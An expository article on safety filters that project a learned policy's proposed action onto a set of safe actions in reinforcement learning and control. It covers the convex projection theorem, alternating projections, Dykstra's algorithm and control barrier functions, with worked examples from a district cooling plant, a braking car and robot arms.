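# Projecting actions onto safe sets in constrained reinforcement learning and control

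## What does it mean to project an action onto a safe set?

Action projection is used in control engineering and reinforcement learning to keep a machine within limits that its designers consider safe. A controller, or a policy learned from experience, proposes an action, such as a torque, a steering angle or a valve setting. The machine executes that action if it is in the set of safe actions, and otherwise executes the nearest action in the set. The technique matters most for learned policies, because nothing guarantees what a neural network will output in a situation it wasn't trained on, and because it learns by trial and error, which can be expensive on a real machine.

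### The loop that projection interrupts

*District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) models a central station that chills water and pumps it to 12 buildings. In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what the controller measures at a given moment. Here it is 37 numbers: the flow of cold water to each building, the temperature of the water coming back from each building, each building's distance from its target temperature, and the gap between the plant's electrical power and a cap. The *action* is 12 numbers, one change of flow per building. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps the state to an action.

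After each action, the plant moves to a new state and the learning algorithm receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. In this plant, the reward falls when buildings drift from their target temperatures, and falls further when some buildings drift much more than others. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1.

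Nothing in this loop rules any action out. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens can discourage unsafe actions, but its size is hard to choose. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target near an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. With penalties of 100 and 200, it earned similar rewards, but it collided half as often with 200. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the arm has to collide with the obstacle before it can learn to avoid it.

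The alternative is to correct the policy's action before it reaches the machine. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that in data-centre cooling, such correction, combined with pretraining on existing behaviour, led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the reward did.

### From clipping to the general problem

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −5 to 5 and the policy outputs 7. The nearest permitted command is 5, so the motor gets 5. An output of −9 becomes −5, and an output of 3 stays 3. Engineers call this clipping or saturation, and it is an example of projection in one dimension.

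Real limits often constrain several parts of an action together. In the cooling plant, electrical power grows with the total flow, so a cap on power limits the sum of the flows. For a smaller plant that sends flows u1 and u2 to two buildings, the cap can be written as u1 + u2 ≤ 1 in suitable units. A proposed action of (0.9, 0.5) exceeds the cap, although neither flow looks excessive alone. The nearest action that satisfies the cap is (0.7, 0.3), which reduces each flow by 0.2.

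Limits also change with the state. For example, a car driving towards a wall might have an acceleration range of −5 to 5 metres per second squared. Far from the wall, every command in that range is safe. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop under full braking. If it is 10 metres from the wall at that speed, the only safe command is −5. If it is any closer, there is no safe command to project onto.

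Write x for the present state, u for the proposed action and U(x) for the safe action set in that state. Projection solves this problem:

minimise ½‖v − u‖² over all actions v, subject to v ∈ U(x)

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, and the ½ only simplifies the derivative. If u is already safe, the smallest possible distance is zero and the answer is u itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in this form and assumes that U(x) is convex, which guarantees a single nearest point. In that paper, an action belongs to U(x) only if some way of acting afterwards keeps every constraint satisfied from then on. This is why the car has to brake 10 metres out, before it has touched anything.

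The proposed action can come from a policy or a person. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives the example of a student driver whom the system overrules when necessary.

Engineers define the safe set by declaring a *failure set*, the states the machine must never reach, and working back from it to the actions that remain safe. For OptLayer, Pham and colleagues read joint limits automatically from the files that robot manufacturers publish. For the collision limits, which took more manual work, they built a simplified shape around every link of the arm and listed the pairs of bodies to keep apart. This gave 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. In a data centre, engineers can derive part of the set from physics. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes safety layers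 built from thermodynamic models.

Designers also choose the distance, often by default. Euclidean distance gives equal weight to changes in each building's flow. If the first building is a hospital, a designer might count squared changes to its flow three times as heavily, which moves the same proposal of (0.9, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) uses weights that vary with the state. Scaling both flows down in proportion would give roughly (0.64, 0.36). Yu and colleagues chose a proportional correction of this kind, with common factors for all the buildings, so their safe layer serves the purpose of a projection but is not a Euclidean projection. All these corrections meet the cap exactly, but they differ in how much cooling each building loses.

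Projection is one way to build a *safety filter*, a mechanism that checks proposed actions and changes the unsafe ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides such filters into a monitor, which checks the proposed action, and an intervention, which replaces it. The replacement need not be close to the proposed action. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the filter replaces an unsafe action with one from a separate fallback policy. A simulated car trained this way finished its tasks with no safety violations.

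### Limits at every step and limits on average

The phrase "constrained reinforcement learning" covers two different promises. Projection is meant to enforce a *hard constraint*: at every step, the executed action lies in U(x). Much of the literature works instead with a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost to each step alongside the reward and limits the expected total:

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ h

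Here Cₜ is the cost at step t and h is the budget. Suppose that hitting the wall has a cost of 1 and ends the run, everything else has a cost of 0, and h is 0.1. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten satisfies the constraint. This kind of constraint is sensible for limiting wear or fuel use, but it does little to protect the wall or people near it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made this objection in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* to constrained policy optimisation, a well-known 2017 algorithm that keeps expected costs within their limit. They wanted every visited state to be safe.

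Wabersich and Zeilinger require that, with at least a chosen probability, all constraints hold at every time step of a run. This allows some risk, but a run with even one violation counts as a failure, even if it looks harmless on average.

In theory, setting the budget h to zero closes the gap, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they never occur. In practice, the learning algorithms meet their budgets only approximately, and *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on how much they might miss by.

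Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) is easy to confuse with action projection because of its name. Each training update first changes the policy to earn more reward, ignoring the constraint. If the resulting policy violates the constraint, a second step replaces it with the closest policy that satisfies an estimate of the constraint. Closeness is measured either between the network's parameters or between the probabilities it assigns to actions. PCPO therefore projects the policy, at most once per update, rather than individual actions. After training, the network's output goes to the motor uncorrected. Accordingly, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, classifies PCPO as "end-to-end" and puts action-correcting layers in a separate "hierarchical" class.

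For a policy that satisfies the budget before an update, Yang and colleagues prove that the expected cost afterwards is at most

h + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update and ε measures how far the new policy's actions can shift the expected cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. That is a worst case, and small updates shrink it. On four control tasks PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than the methods it was compared with, and about 15% more reward. Those are good results for a method that limits averages, but they are still counts of violations. *CSPO* (2026) identifies the same cost of the two-step design: the update restores feasibility only after the reward step.

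### Origins

Clipping is much older than machine learning. Control engineers have always had to design around the maximum output of motors and valves. Model predictive control later included limits in the calculation of the action. The controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead under explicit constraints, executes the first step and plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace their work to this method and to a "safety framework" that Gillula and Tomlin introduced in 2011, in which a precomputed safe controller may override a learning one.

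Roboticists had long computed motions by solving quadratic programs, which are optimization problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. In 2017, OptLayer placed such a program directly after a neural network, in a form that lets gradients pass through it during training. Earlier robot learning systems had used rougher versions of the same idea. Some restricted the range of actions before choosing one, and at least one pushed the robot arm's end point back inside a sphere whenever a command would have moved it outside.

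In 2018, Dalal and colleagues introduced the *safety layer*, which poses the same nearest-action problem but learns its constraints from logged data. Later that year, Wabersich and Zeilinger presented the *predictive safety filter*. It accepts an action only if it can compute a plan that starts with that action and ends in a known safe set. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible. The same approach has since been applied to much larger models. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) places a minimally deviating filter after a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

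### Where it has run

The clearest hardware results come from robotics. Pham and colleagues trained a six-joint industrial arm from scratch, on the real machine, to reach a target beside an obstacle, a cake, which the arm did not hit in six hours of training. Small drones are the other common test bed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a Crazyflie 2.0 both in simulation and in real flight. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) tested a filter on six real quadrotors, but with a velocity bound of 0.2 metres per second, compared with 1 in simulation. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023), a learned filter kept two real drones from colliding with a walking robot. Several of the founding results are from simulation only, including Dalal and colleagues'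 bounded-region tasks and Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum.

Data-centre cooling is a less clear example of projection, although Dalal and colleagues open with the data centre as their motivating case. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling cooling in Google's data centres. According to Cooling Post, the system takes a sensor snapshot every five minutes and picks the actions that minimise predicted energy use within safety constraints, and the local control system verifies them before they take effect. The system therefore chooses among permitted actions, whereas projection moves a forbidden action to the nearest safe one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

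The same survey does include live trials at two commercial facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that they saved about 9% and 13% of energy. The controller sampled allowed actions and discarded the risky ones, so again it did not project. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a production data centre. These plants are good evidence that learned control can work under constraints, but little evidence for projecting actions to the nearest safe point.

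The power systems example is again Yu and colleagues' plant, a simulation modelled on a real station in Hengqin, China, with about 144 megawatts of cooling capacity. The grid operator needs the plant to keep its electrical power below 60 megawatts for 15 minutes, and the safe layer trims the flows whenever the policy's choice would exceed that cap. Yu and colleagues also cite safe-learning proposals for voltage control and emergency load shedding.

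The six hours with the cake show only whether the executed action stayed in the set, not whether the set was the right one. Somebody chose which bodies to keep apart and how much margin to leave, and even a layer that works perfectly won't protect a bystander's hand if nobody listed it. The written variables, thresholds and failure set make up the *constraint specification*. It is a proxy for the harm people want to avoid, so a machine can satisfy it at every step and still cause that harm.

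## What does the projection theorem for convex sets guarantee?

Whatever action the policy proposes, a safety filter has to return one from the safe set its designers have chosen. The *Hilbert projection theorem* guarantees that if this set is non-empty, closed and convex, every proposed action has exactly one nearest point in it.

For a given state, let C be the set of safe actions and u the proposed action. C is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. C is *closed* if it includes its boundary, as the range −5 ≤ v ≤ 5 does and the range v < 5 does not. A *Hilbert space* is a space with a dot product in which every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Euclidean space, where each point is a list of n numbers, is a Hilbert space, and it is enough for actions such as a car's acceleration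 or 12 changes of flow. Infinite-dimensional spaces are needed when an action is a whole curve, such as a steering angle planned continuously over the next ten seconds.

### Exactly one nearest point

The proof uses the *parallelogram law*. For any two vectors a and b,

‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖²

Multiplying out the left side produces the terms 2a·b and −2a·b, which cancel.

Take two safe actions c and c′, and let a = u − c and b = u − c′. Then a − b is c′ − c, and a + b is 2(u − m), where m = (c + c′)/2 is the midpoint between the two safe actions. Rearranging the law gives

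‖c − c′‖² = 2‖u − c‖² + 2‖u − c′‖² − 4‖u − m‖²

Now let d be the greatest lower bound of the distances from u to points of C. It exists because C is non-empty and distances are never negative, though so far nothing shows that any point of C is at distance d exactly. Since C is convex, the midpoint m is also in C, so its distance from u is at least d. Therefore

‖c − c′‖² ≤ 2‖u − c‖² + 2‖u − c′‖² − 4d²

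Uniqueness follows. If c and c′ are both at distance d, the right side is 2d² + 2d² − 4d² = 0, so c and c′ are the same point. For example, if two safe actions are 6 apart and both at distance 5 from the proposal, their midpoint is at distance 4, so neither is the nearest.

To prove that a nearest point exists, we can choose safe actions c₁, c₂, c₃, … with ‖u − cₙ‖² ≤ d² + 1/n, by the definition of d. The inequality then gives ‖cₙ − cₖ‖² ≤ 2/n + 2/k, so the points get arbitrarily close to each other as n and k grow. In a Hilbert space, such a sequence converges to a limit p. This limit is in C because C is closed, and ‖u − p‖ = d because distance is continuous, so p is the nearest point.

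In Euclidean space, existence has a shorter proof. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) starts from any safe action and keeps only the points of C that are at least as close to u as that action is. These points form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches its minimum on such a set. The argument doesn't need convexity. Noferini and Poloni (2026) note in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* that every non-empty closed set in Euclidean space has at least one nearest point to any proposal, while uniqueness depends on the set's shape. They also show that the argument fails with infinitely many coordinates. Their example is a closed set of points whose distances from the origin are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on. The distances approach 1 but never reach it, so no point in the set is nearest to the origin.

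### How to recognise the nearest point

The definition of the nearest point compares p with every other point of C, which is awkward to work with. A more useful test looks only at angles. Let c be any safe action, and move a small fraction t of the way from p towards c. Convexity keeps the new point, p + t(c − p), inside C, so it can't be closer to u than p is:

‖u − p‖² ≤ ‖u − p‖² − 2t(u − p)·(c − p) + t²‖c − p‖²

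Cancelling the common term and dividing by t leaves 2(u − p)·(c − p) ≤ t‖c − p‖². This holds for every t between 0 and 1, however small, so

(u − p)·(c − p) ≤ 0 for every c in C

This is called the *variational inequality* for the projection. Geometrically, the line segments from p to the proposal and from p to any other safe action form an angle of at least 90 degrees.

The test also works in the other direction. If a point p of C passes it, then for every safe action c

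‖u − c‖² = ‖u − p‖² + ‖c − p‖² − 2(u − p)·(c − p) ≥ ‖u − p‖² + ‖c − p‖²

so no c is closer to u than p is. The same line shows that projection moves the action closer to every safe action at once, because ‖p − c‖² is at most ‖u − c‖² − ‖u − p‖². In the small cooling plant, for example, moving the proposal from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) reduces its squared distance to the safe action (0.5, 0.5) from 0.16 to 0.08.

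### Small changes in the proposal

A neural network's proposed action shifts slightly with each reading from a noisy sensor, and the learning algorithm often adds random noise during training. If a small shift in the proposed action could cause a large change in the executed action, the filter would make the machine move jerkily even while respecting every limit.

The test rules this out. Let w be another proposal, with nearest point q. Since q is safe, the test for p gives (u − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. Since p is safe, the test for q gives (w − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two and rearranging gives

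‖p − q‖² ≤ (u − w)·(p − q)

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the right side is at most ‖u − w‖ · ‖p − q‖. Dividing by ‖p − q‖ leaves

‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − w‖

Mathematicians call this property *non-expansiveness*. If noise moves the proposal by 0.1, the executed action moves by at most 0.1. *Averaging and mixing for stochastic perturbations of linear conservative systems* (2022) points out that this bound cannot be tightened, because projection does not move proposals that are already safe.

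The inequality before the last step, which *Extended MF-AFBSDDEswCN and stochastic optimal controls of linear system* (2026) lists alongside the simpler one, is slightly stronger. Its left side is never negative, so the executed action never moves against the direction of the proposal's change. Single components can still behave surprisingly, as the worked example below shows.

Both results depend on the designer's choice of distance. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) proves them for any weighted Euclidean distance, provided that the same weights are used to measure the changes. If changes are measured without weights, a weighted projection can magnify them. In the earlier example, where flow to a hospital counts three times as heavily, (0.9, 0.5) is projected to (0.8, 0.2), and a slightly different proposal, (1.05, 0.45), is projected to (0.925, 0.075). The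 executed flows are about 12% farther apart than the proposed ones. With these weights, the magnification can't exceed a factor of √3, so the executed flow still can't jump when the proposal changes slightly.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem only compares two proposals in the same state. When the state changes, the safe set changes too, so the executed action can change a lot even if the proposal stays the same. Suppose the car is again travelling at 10 metres per second, and its computer holds each command for 0.1 seconds. At 12.05 metres from the wall, the car can accelerate fully for one step and still have room to stop. At 11 metres, the highest safe command is 0, and at 10 metres it is −5. If the policy keeps proposing 5, the executed command therefore falls from 5 to −5, the whole range, within about two metres. If the computer holds each command for 0.01 seconds instead,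 this happens within about 20 centimetres. Non-expansiveness doesn't limit this change, so a designer who wants gentle braking has to make the safe set shrink gradually.

### Formulas for common sets

For some simple shapes the nearest point has a formula, which a controller can evaluate almost instantly.

A *box* gives each component of the action its own lower and upper limit. The squared distance is a sum over components, so each term can be minimised separately, and the projection clips each component to its range.

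A *ball* limits the length of the whole action. With centre z and radius r, a proposal outside the ball goes to

p = z + r(u − z)/‖u − z‖

Suppose a drone's horizontal speed must not exceed 1 metre per second and the policy outputs the velocity (3, 4), which has length 5. Projecting it onto the ball of radius 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction. Projecting it onto a box with limits of −1 and 1 on each component gives (1, 1), which has a different direction and is still too fast.

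A *half-space* is everything on one side of a flat boundary, described by a single linear inequality a·v ≤ b. Here the formula is

p = u − (max(0, a·u − b)/‖a‖²) a

If the proposal u satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and u stays the same. Otherwise the formula moves u back to the boundary along a. The result p is the nearest safe point because it passes the angle test. The difference u − p is a positive multiple of a, and every safe c satisfies a·c ≤ b = a·p, so (u − p)·(c − p) ≤ 0.

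When the inequality is a cap on a sum, all entries of a equal 1, and the formula reduces to subtracting an equal share of the excess from each term. Boyd and Dattorro (2003), in *Alternating Projections*, use this version to bring a matrix's row and column sums within limits. In a plant with 12 buildings, if the total flow exceeded the cap by 0.6, the projection would lower each building's flow by 0.05, whatever its original flow.

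With the two-building constraint u1 + u2 ≤ 1, three proposals work out as follows:

| Proposal | Excess over the cap | Removed from each flow | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (3, 2) | 4 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) |

The proposals (2, 1) and (3, 2) are about 1.41 apart, but they lead to the same executed action. Projection here removes all differences perpendicular to the boundary and fully preserves differences along it. A learning algorithm can lose gradient information as a result, because changing the proposal from (2, 1) to (3, 2) does not affect the plant.

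Changing the proposal from (2, 1) to (2, 0) lowers only the second building's requested flow, but the first building's executed flow rises from 1 to 1.5. Projection subtracts an equal share of the excess from each request, so when one building requests less, the other receives more.

The third result, (1.5, −0.5), also includes a negative flow, which the pump can't deliver. The formula is correct, since this point satisfies u1 + u2 ≤ 1, but the constraints didn't require flows to be nonnegative. With u1 ≥ 0 and u2 ≥ 0 added, (2, 0) projects to (1, 0) instead.

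### The normal cone and sets with many limits

Which proposals end up at a given safe action p? By the angle test, they are the points u for which u − p is in

N(p) = {δ : δ·(c − p) ≤ 0 for every c in C}

This set of directions is the *normal cone* at p. Noferini and Poloni describe it using a flat surface through p, perpendicular to δ, with the proposal on one side and all of C on the other.

If p is in the interior of C, with safe actions all around it, the normal cone contains only the zero vector, so p is the projection only when the policy proposes p itself. On a flat stretch of boundary, the cone is a single ray. At (1, 0) on the line u1 + u2 = 1, it contains the vectors (t, t) with t ≥ 0, so every proposal of the form (1 + t, t) projects to (1, 0). At a corner, the cone is a wedge. For two steering angles, each limited to between −1 and 1, every proposal with both components at least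 1 projects to the corner (1, 1). This includes (1.5, 7) and (3, 2), which point in quite different directions.

Most machines have several limits at once. When every limit is linear, the safe set is the region where a₁·v ≤ b₁, a₂·v ≤ b₂ and so on all hold. If it is also bounded, it is a *polytope*. There is usually no formula for the nearest point, so the controller solves a quadratic program:

minimise ½‖v − u‖² over v, subject to aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ for every i

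OptLayer's quadratic program is of this type. UW-Madison's *Lecture 14 constrained optimization* (2023) uses the curvature of the objective to show that the solution is unique. A squared distance is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A strongly convex function has only one minimum on a closed convex set.

The normal cone gives a practical way to check the solver's answer. For linear limits, the cone at p consists of sums of non-negative multiples of the vectors aᵢ, counting only limits that p meets exactly. So a safe point p is the nearest one if there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, called *multipliers*, with

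u − p = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …

and λᵢ = 0 for every limit with room to spare. Suppose the second building's valve admits a flow of at most 0.2, in addition to the cap of 1 on the total. For the proposal (0.9, 0.5), the nearest safe action is (0.8, 0.2). The correction is (0.1, 0.3), which equals 0.1 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 1). The multipliers are therefore 0.1 for the cap and 0.2 for the valve, and both limits contributed to the change. An engineer who logs these numbers can see which limit keeps overruling the policy.

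### When a condition fails

Convexity is the condition that most often fails in real tasks. Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead and will hit it unless the steering value is at most −1 or at least 1. A proposed value of 0 then has two nearest safe values, −1 and 1. A proposal of 0.01 becomes 1 and a proposal of −0.01 becomes −1, so a change of 0.02 in the network's output changes the steering by 2. If the output fluctuated around 0, the car would swerve from side to side.

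The example has equivalents in higher dimensions. *Chebyshev Sets* (Fletcher and Moors, 2014) considers the plane with an open disc removed. Every point inside the disc has a single nearest point on the bounding circle, except the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle.

Exact ties are rare. Noferini and Poloni prove that, for any closed set in Euclidean space, the points with more than one nearest point in the set have zero volume, a result they credit to Erdős in 1945. A proposal drawn at random from a smooth distribution will almost never be exactly 0. The jump still matters for control because it also affects proposals on either side of the tie. Fletcher and Moors show that the distance to a set, which is the size of the correction, always varies gradually, even where the nearest point jumps. In the steering example, the correction is 0.99 at both 0.01 and −0.01,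 so an alarm based only on its size would miss the swerve.

Without convexity, a safe point can also be closer to the proposal than every safe point around it without being the nearest overall. Suppose the proposal is 0.9, so the nearest safe value is 1. The value −1 is still closer to the proposal than the safe values around it, which all lie further left. A solver that searches locally and starts on the left can therefore stop at −1, making a correction of 1.9 instead of 0.1.

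Any filter that leaves safe steering values unchanged must have this jump. It returns −1 for −1 and 1 for 1, so if its output varied continuously in between, it would pass through 0, which is a collision. The designer can restore convexity by keeping only one side of the obstacle, such as the values from 1 upwards, but this rules out every safe route on the left. Otherwise, another part of the system has to choose a side and stick to it.

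In Euclidean space, a closed set is convex if every point has a unique nearest point in it. *Convexity of Chebyshev Sets Through Differentiability of Distance Function* (2008) attributes this converse of the theorem to Bunt. It implies that for every non-convex closed set, some point has more than one nearest point in the set. According to *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013), Victor Klee asked in 1961 whether the converse holds in every Hilbert space, including infinite-dimensional ones, and the answer is yes for sets that meet a stronger closedness condition. Fletcher and Moors still described the general question as open in 2014.

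If a safe set isn't closed, a proposed action may have no nearest point in it. For example, if safe actions are those strictly below 1 and the policy proposes 2, every safe action has another safe action closer to 2. Adding the boundary solves the mathematical problem, and Noferini and Poloni do so throughout because it doesn't change any distance. In a safety problem, though, the designer may have left the boundary out because an action of exactly 1 touches an obstacle, for example. Then the sound choice is a closed set with a margin, such as u ≤ 0.99.

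An empty set has no nearest point either. The car that is already too close to the wall to stop has an empty set of safe actions, so the theorem does not apply, and the engineer must decide separately what the filter should do.

The theorem also relies on a distance that comes from a dot product. Under the *maximum norm*, which measures a correction by the largest change to any single component, the nearest point may not be unique. If the only constraint is u1 ≤ 1 and the proposal is (2, 0), the first component has to fall by 1. The second can then change by up to 1 in either direction without increasing the maximum, so every point from (1, −1) to (1, 1) is equally near. The solver determines which of them the machine executes, and the choice may vary from one step to the next. Fletcher and Moors trace the problem to straight segments in the boundary of the norm's unit ball. A Euclidean ball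 is round everywhere, so it touches a convex set from outside at only one point.

Even when the nearest point is unique, it changes with the norm, as it did with the extra weight for the hospital. Noferini and Poloni give an example that amounts to finding the point on the line v₁ + 2v₂ = 3 nearest to the origin. That point is (0.6, 1.2) in Euclidean distance, (1, 1) in the maximum norm, and (0, 1.5) when distance is the sum of the absolute changes. The converse also fails under the sum of absolute changes. Fletcher and Moors draw a gentle zigzag line, which is not convex, and show that every point of the plane has a unique nearest point on it, directly above or below.

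### Several sets at once

Often each limit is easy to handle alone but the combination is hard. The method of *alternating projections* projects onto the first set, then onto the second, then onto the first again, and so on. Boyd and Dattorro prove that it converges to a point in both sets whenever the sets are closed and convex and have a point in common. Their proof uses the inequality from the angle test to show that each projection brings the current point closer to every point that the sets share.

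Convergence can take infinitely many steps. For example, if the cap is u1 + u2 ≤ 1 and flows can't be negative, projecting (2, 0) onto the cap gives (1.5, −0.5), and clipping the negative flow gives (1.5, 0), which exceeds the cap again. The next two rounds end at (1.25, 0) and (1.125, 0). The points approach (1, 0) but never reach it, so a controller that stops after a fixed number of rounds executes an action that still breaks a limit. As a partial remedy, Boyd and Dattorro mention stepping somewhat further than each projection requires. This sometimes reaches the shared region in finitely many steps if that region has an interior.

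The limit also need not be the nearest point. Under the cap and the valve limit u2 ≤ 0.2, the nearest safe action to (0.9, 0.5) is (0.8, 0.2). Projecting onto the cap first gives (0.7, 0.3), and then the valve limit gives (0.7, 0.2). That satisfies both limits, so the method stops, with a tenth of the plant's capacity unused. Applying the valve limit first gives (0.9, 0.2) and then (0.85, 0.15), which also satisfies both. The two orders give different points, and neither is the nearest, because each step projects the latest point and ignores the original proposal. Von Neumann showed that the limit is the nearest point for flat sets without edges, such as lines and planes through a common point.

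Dykstra's algorithm, published in 1983, corrects the method by storing what each projection removed and adding it back before the next projection onto the same set. In the example, the first round still ends at (0.7, 0.2). In the second, the algorithm adds back the (0.2, 0.2) removed for the cap, which gives (0.9, 0.4), and projects this onto the cap to get (0.75, 0.25). It then adds back the (0, 0.1) removed for the valve and clips the result to get (0.75, 0.2). The third round ends at (0.775, 0.2) and the fourth at (0.7875, 0.2), with each round halving the remaining distance to (0.8, 0.2). The stored corrections approach (0.1, 0.1) for the cap and (0, 0.2) for the valve, the same contributions found using the multipliers.

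*On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) attributes the algorithm's appeal to the fact that it finds the nearest point in an intersection of sets using only the projections onto the individual sets. In *On Dykstra's algorithm*, Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which it finishes in finitely many steps, but they also study a line and a square for which it can stall for arbitrarily long before moving again. This is a problem for a controller with a deadline, because a point that has stopped moving may still be far from the answer.

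Alternating projections can at least reveal that the limits contradict each other. Suppose the first building needs a flow of at least 0.8 and the second at least 0.5, while the cap stays at 1. The method settles into switching between (0.8, 0.5), which meets both needs, and (0.65, 0.35), which meets the cap. Boyd and Dattorro note that when the sets don't intersect, the method converges to a closest pair of points like this one, if such a pair exists. The distance between the two points, about 0.21, measures how far the requirements are from being compatible.

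### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem applies to one proposal and one set at one moment, and it doesn't require the set to allow for stopping distance. Suppose the car's designers define the set only by the acceleration range from −5 to 5. This set is non-empty, closed and convex, so every proposal has a unique nearest point in it. But a policy that proposes 5 at every step is never corrected and drives the car into the wall.

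The proof doesn't use reward either. Projection moves the action closer to every safe action, including the one that would earn the most, but the nearest safe action may still earn less than a more distant one. The conditions also don't depend on what the numbers represent. The set u1 + u2 ≤ 1 meets all of them, but it still allowed a flow of −0.5 because one inequality was missing.

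## How does a limit on states become a limit on the next action?

Projection needs a set of safe actions, but designers usually write their limits in terms of states. For the car, the distance to the wall, d, must never fall below zero. At 10 metres per second and 8 metres from the wall, the car still satisfies this limit. But it is already inside its 10-metre stopping distance, so even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. Checking the limit in the present state does not reveal the coming collision. Predicting one step ahead hardly helps, because with steps of 0.1 seconds the predicted position stays in front of the wall until the car is about a metre away.

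### States the machine can stay inside

The car must still be able to stop before the wall. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so d must be at least v²/10, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The states that satisfy this inequality form a *control invariant set*, meaning that some choice of actions can keep the system in the set for ever. Full braking is such a choice here, because it shortens the stopping distance exactly as fast as the car approaches the wall. The larger set d ≥ 0, which the rule describes, is not control invariant, because it includes the car at 8 metres, where it can no longer stop in time.

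Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, distinguish the stated constraint, which concerns only the present moment, from the safe action set, which must also account for every later step. They warn that this set can be complicated and non-convex, and prohibitively difficult to compute exactly, so a designer may have to settle for a smaller convex set inside it.

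### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* provides a smaller set of this kind. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a control invariant set and negative outside it, together with a limit on how fast it may fall. For the car, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2 × 5)

This is the distance that an emergency stop would leave between the car and the wall.

The idea goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). If the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary, a system without inputs stays in the set h ≥ 0 exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. A filter that enforced only this condition would do nothing while the car had any distance to spare, then brake fully the moment it had none. Such controllers are discontinuous and may chatter, meaning they switch rapidly back and forth (Ames, Xu et al.,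 2016, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*).

Wieland and Allgöwer, who first proposed control barrier functions in 2007, required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set. Under this condition, the car could never use up any spare distance, so it would have to brake fully whenever it was moving, even a kilometre from the wall.

The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues uses a condition in between:

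dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. In the general version, any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh. The spare distance may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the distance does.

To see why h cannot become negative, multiply it by e^(αt). The derivative of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes non-negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, so

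h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If h starts positive, it stays positive.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set h ≥ 0, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some function α.

The general theorem also requires the filtered controller to be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which this holds. But the other 2016 paper notes that its continuity proof doesn't cover cases where the action is also limited, as it usually is on real machines.

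### From a rate of change to a linear constraint

In many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The function f describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and g describes the effect of each unit of action. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

In any given state, everything on the right except u is a known number or vector. The barrier condition is therefore a single linear inequality in the action, which describes a half-space. Writing u for the proposal and a for the action to execute, the filter solves a quadratic program:

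minimise ½‖a − u‖² over a, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)a) ≥ −αh(x)

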